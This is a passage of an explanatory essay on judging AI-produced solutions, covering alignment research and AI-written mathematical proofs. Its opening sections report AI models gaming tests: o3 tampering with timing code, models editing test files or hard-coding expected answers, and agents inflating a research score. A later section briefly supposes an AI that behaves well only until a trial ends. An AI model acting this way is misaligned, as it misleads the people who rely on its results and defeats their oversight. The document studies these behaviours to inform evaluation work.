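where Var measures how widely each one varies. If quality and error vary equally, a solution that scores 4 points above average is on average only 2 points better. Choosing the highest scorer still helps in this example. It may not help at all if some solutions can get a perfect score by cheating, because the top of the list will then consist of cheats.

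In *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), METR reported that OpenAI's o3 model cheated in 39 of 128 attempts at one set of research tasks. When asked to make a program faster, for example, o3 sometimes interfered with how the scoring code measured time. In another attempt, it searched the computer's memory for the correct answer, which the scoring program had already calculated. On a larger set of tasks, where models usually couldn't see the scoring code, o3 cheated in less than 1 per cent of attempts. METR asked o3 ten times whether this behaviour matched the user's intention, and it answered no every time. The model therefore had some information about the user's intention that the score left out.

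It is often hard to tell whether a model passed a test by cheating. Ziqian Zhong, Aditi Raghunathan and Nicholas Carlini avoided this difficulty in *ImpossibleBench* (2025) by changing the tests to contradict the written instructions, so any program that passed had to violate them. In one version based on real software projects, GPT-5 passed 76 per cent of the altered tests. Some models edited the test files, and others wrote code that recognised the test and returned the expected answer. Cheating fell close to zero when the researchers hid the tests, but an honest model then can't use them to find its own mistakes.

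These results are from 2025, and later models may cheat more or less often. The impossible tests are still a good way to measure this, because people can use them without understanding the code a model writes.

### Is alignment research easier to judge than to do?

Alignment research studies how to make AI systems do what people intend. Some of its problems have no agreed test for a solution. For instance, researchers can't yet say precisely what would show that an AI system much more capable than people will stay honest. If AI systems do much of this research, people will have to decide which of their results to accept.

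Jan Leike, who led alignment work at OpenAI, argued in *Why I'm Optimistic About Our Alignment Approach* (2022) that people can approve solutions to problems they cannot state well because evaluating is generally easier than producing. His examples included NP problems, consumer products and academic papers. In *Where I Agree and Disagree with Eliezer* (2022), Paul Christiano, one of the inventors of AI debate, wrote that checking is much easier than producing in almost every area of research and development. For example, a scientist can often recognise a good idea that they would never have had.

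In *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation in General* (2022), John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, objects to the general principle that checking a solution is easier than producing one. NP is by definition the class of problems whose answers are easy to check, so examples from NP cannot show that the principle holds in general. Checking is harder than producing in Turing's halting problem, because writing a program that stops is trivial, but no algorithm can always tell whether a given program stops.

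A client could avoid the problem in that example by accepting only programs that come with a proof that they stop. The client would reject many programs that do stop, but would never accept one that doesn't. This works because people know what such a proof looks like. It doesn't work for a proposal to keep a powerful AI system honest, because researchers don't agree on what evidence the proposal should come with.

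Wentworth also gives the everyday example of a portable air conditioner with a single hose. It blows indoor air outside, so warm air leaks in to replace it. Buyers feel the cold air in front of the machine and leave good reviews. Christiano disputed how much cooling such a machine loses, and the two argued at length. Their disagreement suggests that consumer products aren't always as easy to evaluate as Leike's list implies. Wentworth argues in *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research to an AI?* (2023) that a client who doesn't understand a problem can't tell a good solution from one that only looks good.

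Part of the dispute arises because "easier" can mean either less effort or more reliable. Leike is right about effort, since reading a paper takes hours and writing one takes months. But reviewers can be unreliable. In 2021 the AI conference NeurIPS sent 882 submissions to two separate committees, which disagreed about whether to accept 23 per cent of them. Committees that each accepted a quarter of the papers at random would have disagreed on about 38 per cent, so the reviewers did better than chance, but they were far less reliable than a proof checker.

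In *Can We Safely Automate Alignment Research?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith sorts research by how people can evaluate it. In "number-go-up" research, a score measures progress. In "normal science", people run experiments and judge the results by the usual standards of a field. Conceptual research is closer to philosophy, and people evaluate it mainly by thinking about whether the arguments are good. One such question is whether a given body of evidence would justify trusting an AI system. Carlsmith thinks conceptual research is the hardest to evaluate, and that AI systems should first help with the other two kinds, partly to develop better ways of judging conceptual work.

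### What the experiments found

In *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), Anthropic reported a test on number-go-up research. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 looked for ways to train a strong model using only the judgements of a weaker one. The score was

(result − weak model's result) / (result with correct answers − weak model's result),

so 0 means that the strong model did no better than its weak teacher, and 1 means that it did as well as if it had learned from correct answers. Two human researchers reached 0.23 in a week. The AI agents reached 0.97 after five more days, at a cost of about $18,000.

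This supported Leike's view, since checking each idea only required running the scoring program. But the agents also found ways to raise the score without solving the problem. One noticed that the most common answer to a mathematics question was usually correct, and trained the strong model on those answers instead of its teacher's. The researchers spotted such cases and excluded them. Even so, the score rose by much more than the researchers' ability to train a useful model. The best method scored 0.94 on new mathematics problems but 0.47 on programming, and it brought no significant improvement when Anthropic tried it on one of its production models.

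Other experiments tested how well experts judge ideas in ordinary AI research. In a 2024 study by Chenglei Si and colleagues, experts who read only written descriptions of research ideas rated the AI's ideas as more novel than those from human experts. For *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (2025), the team had 43 researchers each spend more than 100 hours carrying out a randomly assigned idea from either the AI or a human expert. Reviewers who didn't know where the ideas came from then judged the finished projects. Scores for the AI ideas fell significantly more than scores for the human ones, and the human ideas scored higher on several measures.

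*Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Jiaxin Wen and colleagues, 2025) tested a related skill, predicting which of two ideas for solving the same problem will do better in experiments. Experts in language processing were right 48.9 per cent of the time, no better than guessing. A language model trained for the task was right 64.4 per cent of the time on the same comparisons.

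Running the experiment solves this problem only if the experiment is honest. *ASMR-Bench* (2026) tested whether auditors could find sabotage in the code of nine machine-learning projects, where a small change had altered the conclusions. The best AI auditor, Gemini 3.1 Pro, rated a sabotaged project as more suspicious than an honest one about 77 per cent of the time. Its first suggested repair was right in 42 per cent of cases. People with AI help also struggled.

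Together, the experiments support Christiano's view when people can run a trustworthy test and Wentworth's when they have to judge by reading. They provide little direct evidence about conceptual research, because an experimenter needs an answer key to score a judge, and a conceptual problem that has one is already much less difficult. A judge's record on settled questions would be some evidence, but it might not carry over to AI systems unlike any people have dealt with before.

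### Guaranteed safe AI

One response is to turn the vague problem into an exact one. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, proposes that an AI system should come with a proof of safety. The proposal has three parts:

- A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect the world.
- A safety specification says which effects are acceptable.
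- A verifier checks a proof that the system meets the specification in the world model, or that it fails to do so with at most some small probability.

Suppose an AI system that nobody understands controls an insulin pump. The world model would describe how food, exercise and insulin change a patient's blood sugar. The specification might require blood sugar to stay within certain limits. If the proof is valid, doctors can rely on it without knowing how the controller works, but only for patients whose bodies the model describes accurately.

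That condition limits the guarantee. Let ε be the highest probability of harm that the proof allows, and let δ be the probability that the world model is wrong in a way that matters. The most that people can conclude is

P(harm) ≤ ε + δ.

If ε is one in a billion and δ is one in a hundred, making the proof a thousand times stronger would have no noticeable effect on the total. P(harm) also covers only what the specification counts as harm. If the specification covers only blood sugar, a pump that keeps it perfect by waking the patient every hour would pass.

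Andrew Dickson argues against the proposal in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024). He says that nobody has models of biology or human society that could support strong guarantees about the dangers people fear most, and that even if the laws in those models were perfect, people couldn't measure the starting conditions accurately enough. In a 2025 reply to such critiques, Nora Ammann argued that a world model can allow for a range of possibilities where people are unsure, so it doesn't have to predict everything. The pump's model could cover every plausible response to insulin, for example. But there may be no controller that is safe for all of those responses, which would make a proof impossible.

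Progress since then has mostly been in the third part. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency set aside £59 million for a programme on this approach under Dalrymple, and AI systems have made proofs far easier to produce than anyone could have assumed in 2024. Claude's proofs about 123 software libraries fit the pattern well. The world model was a description of a RISC-V processor, and the specification was that the program doesn't crash. A good model of the processor was available because engineers built it to follow exact rules, but nobody has a comparable model of a patient, let alone a society.

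Miranda is more hopeful about specifications and suspects that most of what people care about, even love, could be expressed mathematically. Even if so, people would still have to recognise the right formula among the wrong ones. They can't do that by proving theorems from a formula unless they already know which theorems should be true.

### What people can do about a badly stated problem

The simplest remedy is to revise the statement when a solution reveals a fault in it. The errata to the Clay Institute's text, for example, add that in the periodic problem the pressure must be periodic too. Without this condition, a pressure that falls steadily in one direction could make a fluid at rest start to move as a whole and reach any speed. After OpenAI's proof, people who wanted a harder problem could easily revise the statement, because the proof had shown them that they needed only to delete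 the force.

Revising a problem's statement can be unfair to somebody who has already met the old terms. Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Description and Rules* (2018) gives the institute sole power to award prizes and to modify or interpret its rules. OpenAI said that it didn't intend to claim the prize, which avoided one possible argument. It generally seems fairer to credit the solution to the question as written and then pose the better question separately. This also leaves a record of how the first statement went wrong.

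People who can't state a problem better in advance can still ask what follows from a proposed solution. Cao and colleagues and the three mathematicians who studied analytic forces did this for Navier–Stokes, and specialists learned more about what OpenAI's theorem means from these results than from its statement. A customer who ordered a program can ask for its output in awkward cases that the specification doesn't mention. Someone judging an alignment research idea can ask for a prediction about an experiment before anyone runs it. People can often recognise a bad consequence even if they could never have written a rule against it. They still have to ask about the right cases, and an opponent in a debate may suggest some they would have missed.

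Approval can also come in stages. Faisal notes that the Clay Institute requires publication and then two years of general acceptance before it awards a prize. For a design, the stages might be a simulation, a prototype and use by a few volunteers. If each stage has an independent chance d of exposing a particular flaw, the chance that the flaw gets through k stages is

(1 − d)^k.

With d = 1/2 and five stages, that is about 3 per cent. But d can be zero at every stage before the last. Some flaws appear only when millions of people use a system, and an AI system that can tell a trial from real use might behave well until the trial is over. In *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (2022), Wentworth warns that trial and error doesn't work for problems that people fail to notice or that do irreparable damage the first time.

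Somebody also has to decide when a solution may move to the next stage. In *The Wandering Must Continue*, Park (2026) proposes public "offices of mathematical assurance", based on air-safety investigators and funded by governments rather than AI companies, to examine machine-made reasoning in areas such as medicine and infrastructure. Park argues that the useful question after a failure is what the model of the situation left out, since the certificate was probably valid. An office could also ask this question before approval, and could set conditions for withdrawing approval.

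Withdrawing approval works only if people can undo what they approved. A hospital can switch back to its old insulin pumps if it has kept them and its staff still know how to use them. A company can replace a faulty program within hours, but it can't recall a model whose weights thousands of people have downloaded. When the problem statement is doubtful, it makes sense to demand much more evidence for a step nobody can reverse than for one they can undo the next day.

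## What is lost when a correct result is not understood?

People were arguing about correct results that nobody could follow long before AI systems produced any. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken used a computer to prove the four-colour theorem, which Francis Guthrie had conjectured in 1852. It says that four colours are enough to colour any map so that no two countries that share a border have the same colour.

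The proof that six colours are enough for any map is short. Euler's formula, which relates the numbers of countries, borders and corners on a map, implies that every map has a country with at most five neighbours. Remove that country, then another with at most five neighbours among those left, and continue until the map is empty. Then put the countries back in reverse order, colouring each as it returns. Each has at most five neighbours when it returns, so at least one of the six colours is free.

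With four colours this can fail, because the neighbours of a returning country may already use all four. Someone then has to recolour part of the map to free a colour. Alfred Kempe published a method for doing so in 1879, and Percy Heawood found the mistake in it eleven years later.

Appel and Haken looked at clusters of countries instead of single countries. They listed 1,834 clusters and showed that any smallest counterexample must contain at least one of them. A computer then checked that none of the clusters can occur in a smallest counterexample, because one could always turn a four-colouring of a smaller map into one of the whole map. So there is no smallest counterexample, and therefore no counterexample.

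Anyone who follows the six-colour argument knows why six colours are enough. The four-colour proof gives no comparable reason. All 1,834 clusters pass the test, but nobody can say why they should. Haken didn't expect people to read the details. He told a congress in Helsinki that the computer could print the full proof, "perhaps on 30,000 pages; but who wanted to see it?" (quoted in Gamburd, *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan*, 2026).

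### Is it knowledge if a computer did the work?

The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued in 1979 that mathematicians who accept Appel and Haken's proof of the four-colour theorem have changed what they mean by "proof". Mathematicians can go through a traditional proof from start to finish. Nobody could do that with Appel and Haken's, so anyone who accepts it must also believe that a carefully written program on a working computer gives correct results. The evidence for that belief comes from experience, like the evidence that a thermometer works. Tymoczko concluded that people know the theorem only empirically, and wrote that such use of computers "introduces empirical experiments into mathematics" (quoted in the slides *Computers, mathematical proof, and the nature of the human mind*).

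Swart (1980) replied that we can reasonably regard every mathematical truth as a priori, meaning knowable by reasoning alone, however people arrived at it. This doesn't quite answer Tymoczko, because people may know a truth in some other way even if it could be known by reasoning alone. Swart also proposed a new category between conjectures and theorems.

The philosopher Tyler Burge gave a more direct answer in 1998. Someone who works through a long proof has to remember having proved the earlier lemmas. They infer the theorem from those lemmas, and memory only keeps the lemmas available. They aren't doing an experiment on their own brain, and don't need to test their memory before relying on it. Burge held that testimony works similarly. People have a right, which he called an entitlement, to accept what they are told if they understand it and have no particular reason to doubt it. (Internet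 Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Tyler Burge* notes that he took a similar view of perception, where a belief can have a warrant without a justifying reason.) He extended this view to computers. A mathematician who accepts the output of Appel and Haken's program relies on the reasoning the program carried out, and the grounds for the belief are still mathematical. The mathematician would have to give up the belief if the computer turned out to be faulty.

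Burge's reply suits Appel and Haken, because they knew what their program was doing at each step and could have done any single step by hand. It doesn't extend to an AI model's report. Suppose a neural network with a perfect record in tests reported that all 1,834 clusters were fine. Its record would be good evidence, but from experience, since nobody could say what reasoning it had done. A proof checker largely removes this difficulty. People know the rules that Lean's kernel applies, so the kernel carries out their reasoning even when an opaque model wrote the proof. If Burge is right, mathematicians could know the Riemann hypothesis on mathematical grounds from a checked proof that nobody had followed.

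Tymoczko and Burge disagree much more about what kind of knowledge this is than about how confident people should be. The kernel bugs of 2026 support Tymoczko's point that people have to test the instrument. But Kempe's mistake went unnoticed for eleven years in a proof that anyone could survey, so mathematics was already uncertain before computers.

Benjamin Friedman of the Université du Québec à Montréal accepts results that computers have verified but doesn't count them as knowledge. In Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026), Friedman calls believing a claim because Lean has verified it "basically an appeal to authority". Friedman's standard comes from René Descartes, who accepted a claim only after trying as hard as possible to doubt it. For example, someone who doubts that a straight line meets a circle in at most two points can try to picture a third,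 and will be convinced by failing. Lean automates the doubting but doesn't improve anyone's mental picture.

By that standard, mathematicians don't know most of the theorems they cite, because they have never worked through the proofs. Friedman could accept this, since the standard is a method for doing mathematics well rather than a rule about what to believe. But citing a theorem whose proof some colleague has followed is still different from citing one whose proof nobody has followed.

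### What do mathematicians want from a proof?

In "On Proof and Progress in Mathematics" (1994), the Fields medallist William Thurston wrote that the argument over the four-colour theorem had little to do with doubts about its truth, and that people also wanted to understand the proof. He thought mathematicians should ask how they advance human understanding of mathematics, and that proving theorems is one part of that. Bessis (2026), in *The fall of the theorem economy*, quotes him putting it more bluntly: "The product of mathematics is clarity and understanding."

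In an open letter from September 2026, 25 Fields Medallists called solving problems "only a tool and proxy" for conceptual understanding and insight (quoted in Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026, *AI has its own style in mathematical proving*).

Hales cares most that mathematics is consistent and has "unparalleled reliability in support of science and civilization". His experience with the referees of his Kepler proof helps to explain this. An engineer who uses a theorem to design a code for correcting transmission errors mainly needs the theorem to be true.

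The philosophers Silvia De Toffoli and Eamon Duede think that a proof has to be both correct and intelligible. In *After Math* (2026), they distinguish a logical notion of proof, which a machine can check, from an intelligible one, which gives people ideas they can grasp, share and build on. For most of history the two went together, because nobody could produce a very complicated logical proof without first having some of the ideas. AI systems can now produce a logical proof without an intelligible one. De Toffoli and Duede therefore say that OpenAI gave an answer to the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026, but not clearly a solution. They cite the Clay Mathematics Institute, which says it wants a proof because a proof gives "not only certitude, but also understanding".

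They don't think intelligibility is enough either. One of their examples is Thurston's own theorem about a large class of three-dimensional spaces. In 1993 Arthur Jaffe and Frank Quinn complained that his great insight had come with incomplete proofs and that such work could block a field instead of inspiring it.

Part of this is a dispute about the word "solution". OpenAI's theorem settles the question it addresses, whatever people call it. Oddly, under De Toffoli and Duede's definition, an answer can become a solution months later because somebody explains it, even if the original proof hasn't changed. This may already have begun for Navier–Stokes, where other mathematicians have written a readable account of how the forced solution works. But they also argue that mathematics is about more than solving problems. Mathematicians develop concepts, ask new questions and connect distant fields,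 and a certified answer doesn't do any of this for them.

De Toffoli and Duede add in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that proofs give people reasons that don't depend on anyone's word, because a reader can in principle check them. Nobody can check 17 million lines by reading them. But a sceptic can write a new proof checker and run it, as several people have, whereas most appeals to authority can't be tested in a comparable way.

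### Four things that may be missing

Someone who says a proof leaves something out may mean that people don't know the result is true, that they can't reuse it, that the proof explains nothing, or that nobody learned much by finding it. These complaints are largely independent.

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis has passed so many machine checks that there is little reason to doubt the result. Anyone can use the statement, and thousands of results that assumed the hypothesis now hold without that assumption. The method is harder to reuse. Someone who wants to prove a similar result for a broader family of functions needs to know which steps depend on special features of the original family, and people don't yet know whether the central estimate does. An AI system might adapt the method anyway, in which case people could have the new theorem without understanding either proof.

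Reuse also depends on good definitions. In Zulip Chat Archive's *Discussion* (2025), a thread on a forum for Lean users, Joseph Myers points out that people who build part of Mathlib also learn why one definition works better than another. An AI system might write a thousand proofs from awkward definitions and tidy each one without reporting that the definitions were the problem, whereas people writing those proofs by hand would have complained much sooner.

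A result can be certain and easy to use but still lack an explanation. The four-colour theorem now has a formal proof, and anybody can cite it. Yet in 1998 Thomas wrote in *An Update on the Four-Color Theorem* that the theorem was "not yet fully understood", although Thomas and three colleagues had recently published a simpler proof.

The search for the four-colour proof taught people a great deal. Heawood used the sound part of Kempe's argument to prove that five colours are enough, and later mathematicians developed the clusters and the ways of testing them. According to a post on the computer scientist Richard Lipton's blog, *The Four Color Theorem* (2009), Haken said that he and Appel had done only "the last 20 percent" and were the fifth generation to work on the problem. If an AI system had found the proof in 1880, those generations would have had less reason to develop these methods.

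In the Zulip thread, Terence Tao says that most of this value goes to the researchers themselves, as skill and experience. Some of it reaches readers through small choices, such as the order in which an author introduces the parts of an argument. Klowden and Tao see a similar problem in teaching, where students who go straight to AI tools get correct answers to their coursework but don't build the skills it was meant to develop.

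### "Odorless" proofs

Klowden and Tao say that mathematicians judge an argument partly by its "smell", the impression they get before checking the steps. A proof smells good if it shows where the main difficulty was, which step overcame it, and which steps are routine. This helps readers apply the idea elsewhere and makes the argument more robust, since a wrong sign in one calculation is easier to repair if the overall strategy is clear.

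An AI system trained only for formal correctness could produce what Klowden and Tao call "odorless" proofs, which look well written and pass every test but give a reader much less insight than expected. The closest example they give is AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system whose solutions to problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad were correct but contained redundant or inexplicable steps. Proof checkers such as Lean make a proof's "smell" less important as a warning of errors, but they don't help a reader find the main idea.

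Gamburd blames the way developers train these systems. A proof checker's verdict is exact and easy to get, so developers use it as the reward, but this reward is the same for a clear proof and an obscure one. Developers could also reward shorter or clearer proofs, but clarity is much harder to score.

### How AI proofs differ from human ones

Researchers have started to measure some of these differences. Aryal (2026), in *Studying proof data with proof theory*, took a random 96 of the 524 projects in OpenAI's library of AI-written Lean proofs and compared them with Mathlib. Aryal's main measure concerns repetition. In Lean, an author can prove an intermediate claim once, name it, and use it again. If the claim's proof has p steps and the author uses it u times, naming it makes the whole proof shorter when

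(u − 1) · p > u + 1.

The left side counts the steps saved, and the right side is the length the name adds. For a proof with 10 steps and three uses, this is 20 > 4, so the name is worthwhile. With only one use, the left side is 0 and the name makes the proof longer.

For each proof, Aryal calculated three sizes:

- S is the size with no named claims, so that every repeated piece appears in full.
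- A is the size with only those of the author's named claims that save space.
- G is the size with a name for any repeated piece that would save space, whether or not the author named it.

The "realized" share of the available compression is then

Σ log₂(S/A) / Σ log₂(S/G),

where each sum runs over all the proofs in a collection. A share near 100 per cent means that authors named nearly everything worth naming.

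| Collection | All proofs | Proofs without automated tactics |
|---|---|---|
| Mathlib | 73% | 86% |
| Human research projects | 61% | 82% |
| OpenAI's library | 31% | 55% |
| Gauss's sphere-packing proofs | 14% | 33% |

The last column is the fairer comparison. Automated tactics such as `omega` fill a proof with repeated pieces that no author could name, and OpenAI's proofs use these tactics more often. Even with these tactics excluded, the AI-written proofs contain much more avoidable repetition.

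The savings in space are small, though. Aryal's averages imply that naming repeated pieces could shorten an OpenAI proof by about 8 per cent, and that the useful names already present save about 2 per cent. For Mathlib the figures are just under 3 per cent and 2 per cent. So the figures of 31 and 73 per cent don't mean that AI proofs are more than twice as long as they need to be.

The measure counts only identical pieces, whereas a mathematician's lemma is usually a general statement that applies to many different cases, so the result doesn't mean that OpenAI's proofs are less than half as easy to understand. Aryal also found that 40 per cent of OpenAI's proofs would be shorter without their intermediate claims, compared with 13 per cent of Mathlib's and 26 per cent of those in the human research projects. But a claim that is used only once may help readers by marking a stage in the argument,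 and about three quarters of Mathlib's named claims are used only once. Mathlib is also unusually polished, because reviewers shorten and tidy proofs before accepting them. The human research projects are a better match for OpenAI's work, but Aryal had only 11 of them, from two efforts.

Li and colleagues asked AI models to prove, in ordinary language, all 465 propositions of Euclid's *Elements* in order, using only Euclid's definitions and assumptions and the propositions already proved. For each proposition, they compared the results the AI's proof cites with those cited in a standard English edition. Their score is the number of results cited in both proofs divided by the number cited in at least one. For example, if one proof cites A, B and C and the other cites B, C and D, the score is 2/4, or 0.5.

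Three runs of Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.68 on average when compared with one another, but only about 0.37 when compared with Euclid. Definitions and basic assumptions made up about 40 per cent of the AI citations, compared with 13 per cent of Euclid's. The models tended to argue from these where Euclid cited an earlier theorem. Most of the AI proofs still followed Euclid's route and differed only in how much detail they cited, but about 27 per cent of the Opus proofs took a different route.

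The figure of 0.68 comes from comparing a model with itself, and a person who proved the same theorem three times would probably be consistent too. Li and colleagues report that different models also resemble one another more than they resemble Euclid, but some models depart from Euclid more often than others. Claude Fable 5.1 took a different route from Euclid in 34 of the 465 proofs, and GPT-6 Astra did so in 161. The models were also compared with only one human author, Euclid, who often left basic assumptions unstated.

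Both studies found measurable patterns in AI proofs, but neither tested how well readers understood the proofs. To find out whether these patterns make a proof harder to understand, researchers would have to give mathematicians different proofs of the same theorem and test whether they could adapt them.

### Can a solution spoil a problem?

Tao has also worried about what happens to a field when AI solves its main problem. He raised this concern about the Navier–Stokes equations on 3 September 2026, five days before OpenAI announced its result. The answer has little direct use in physics or weather forecasting, because people who simulate fluids already know from experience what their methods can and can't do. Mathematicians valued the problem largely for the further advances it could lead to, and Tao feared that a solution produced mainly by AI would ruin the problem as a source of such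 advances.

Thurston described something similar in his essay, decades before AI could have caused it. In the 1970s he proved so many theorems about foliations, which are ways of dividing a space into layers, that within a few years most other people had left the field. They had heard that he was "cleaning it out". Thurston thought plenty of interesting questions remained, and he partly blamed his papers for the departures. People in the field wanted to understand how he thought, but the papers recorded his results in a style that few readers could follow. When he moved on to three-dimensional spaces, he put much more effort into explaining his ideas.

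So far, mathematicians have kept working on the Navier–Stokes problem. Within three months of OpenAI's announcement, they had shown where its method can't work, extended the result to many other forces, and solved the version without a force. This is weak evidence against Tao's fear, since the harder version was still open for most of that time, some of the work had begun earlier, and mathematicians took years to leave Thurston's field.

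András Juhász of Oxford argues in Proofs and Prompts' *AI and Mathematics* (2026) that mathematicians should preserve the human ability to understand and explore mathematics, but shouldn't reserve unsolved problems for people merely to protect a familiar way of working. Tao could agree that this ability should be preserved and still doubt that it will survive if people have no famous problems to practise on, though nobody has measured how much it depends on them.

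### Can understanding come later?

People have already explained or simplified some AI proofs. An AI proof connected with one of Paul Erdős's problems used p-adic number theory, which Tao considered overkill. He converted it by hand into a more elementary argument in about half an hour. Ben Green produced a shorter version of the proof about Landau–Siegel zeros. Bucci (2026), in *L'AI dimostra un teorema. Ma è il matematico a spiegare perché funziona*, describes how Giorgio Parisi and Francesco Zamponi used Claude to complete a proof that had been open for years. It concerns jamming, in which loose particles lock into a rigid mass. Bucci leaves it to the mathematician to explain why the proof works.

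A person who worked closely with the AI can sometimes explain a result quickly. Gamburd recounts that Tristan Buckmaster explained the main ideas of his August 2026 work with Levent Alpöge to Tao in a half-hour phone call, although the work had used AI and Lean. But when OpenAI released its Navier–Stokes proof in September, nobody was publicly known to have read all 166 pages.

AI systems can also simplify formal proofs. Hales reports that the AI-written proof about sphere packing in 24 dimensions began at about 500,000 lines and was later pruned to about 200,000. (*Scientific American*'s figure of 120,000 lines for the project may refer to a different part or version of the code.) According to Aryal, one tool more than halves the length of AI proofs on competition problems, and another reorganises them into reusable lemmas. The largest reduction is still that of the Riemann proof, which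 took only five days.

A shorter proof isn't necessarily clearer, because programmers can save lines by removing names, comments and intermediate steps that would have helped a reader.

Formal proofs allow experiments that are difficult with ordinary proofs. *Math Buddy AI* mentions Tao's suggestion to run ablation studies on Lean proofs, removing a part to see what fails. If someone deletes an assumption and the proof still compiles, the proof didn't need it. If the proof fails at a particular lemma, the reader learns where the assumption matters, but somebody still has to work out why. The failure also doesn't show that the theorem needs the assumption, because another proof might avoid it.

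The record of an AI system's search may be useful too. In the Zulip thread, Eric Vergo pointed out that software can store every failed attempt, error message and change of strategy, while people forget their failed attempts and wipe their blackboards. Tao replied that when he used Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, the intermediate attempts were in some ways more interesting than the final results. Timothy Chow doubted that recording everything is the right answer, because the clutter can make an argument harder to follow.

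These examples show that people can sometimes understand an AI proof later, but not how often. Mathematicians report the proofs they managed to explain, and they have concentrated on famous theorems and short arguments. Most of the 722 manuscripts OpenAI released in October are not short and do not prove famous theorems.

People may have little reason to explain an AI proof, because the theorem already has an author. Bessis saw a similar problem with his own work. He had already left academia to found a company when he announced what he considers his best theorem on the last slide of a talk. He hoped that a younger mathematician would write out the proof, but later decided that by claiming the theorem he had removed the incentive to do so. Universities and journals could change this by giving more credit for explanations.

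The four-colour theorem is the longest test so far of relying on a proof that people cannot fully check. *The Four Color Theorem* reports that mathematicians found and fixed several errors of detail in Appel and Haken's proof, and that a newer proof avoids some of their trickier arguments. But the newer proof still needs an extensive computer calculation, and after fifty years nobody has found a proof that people can check without a computer.

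A correct result may have no proof short enough for people to understand. Logicians can show that some theorems have no proof of reasonable length. Suppose an algorithm could calculate, from the length of any statement, a limit on the length of its shortest proof, if it has one. A computer could then decide whether a statement is provable by trying every possible proof up to that limit. Alonzo Church and Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no algorithm can decide this in general, so for any limit an algorithm can calculate, some theorem's shortest proof is longer.

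That argument doesn't identify which theorems are the hard ones. The Riemann hypothesis looked like a candidate when its only known proof ran to 17 million lines, but a rewrite then made it more than 200 times shorter. The mathematician Timothy Gowers, quoted by Gamburd, has proposed a stricter test for AI mathematics. He wants to see proofs whose methods are new and surprising but "with hindsight come to seem beautiful and natural". People will be able to apply that test to the Riemann proof once somebody can explain its central estimate.
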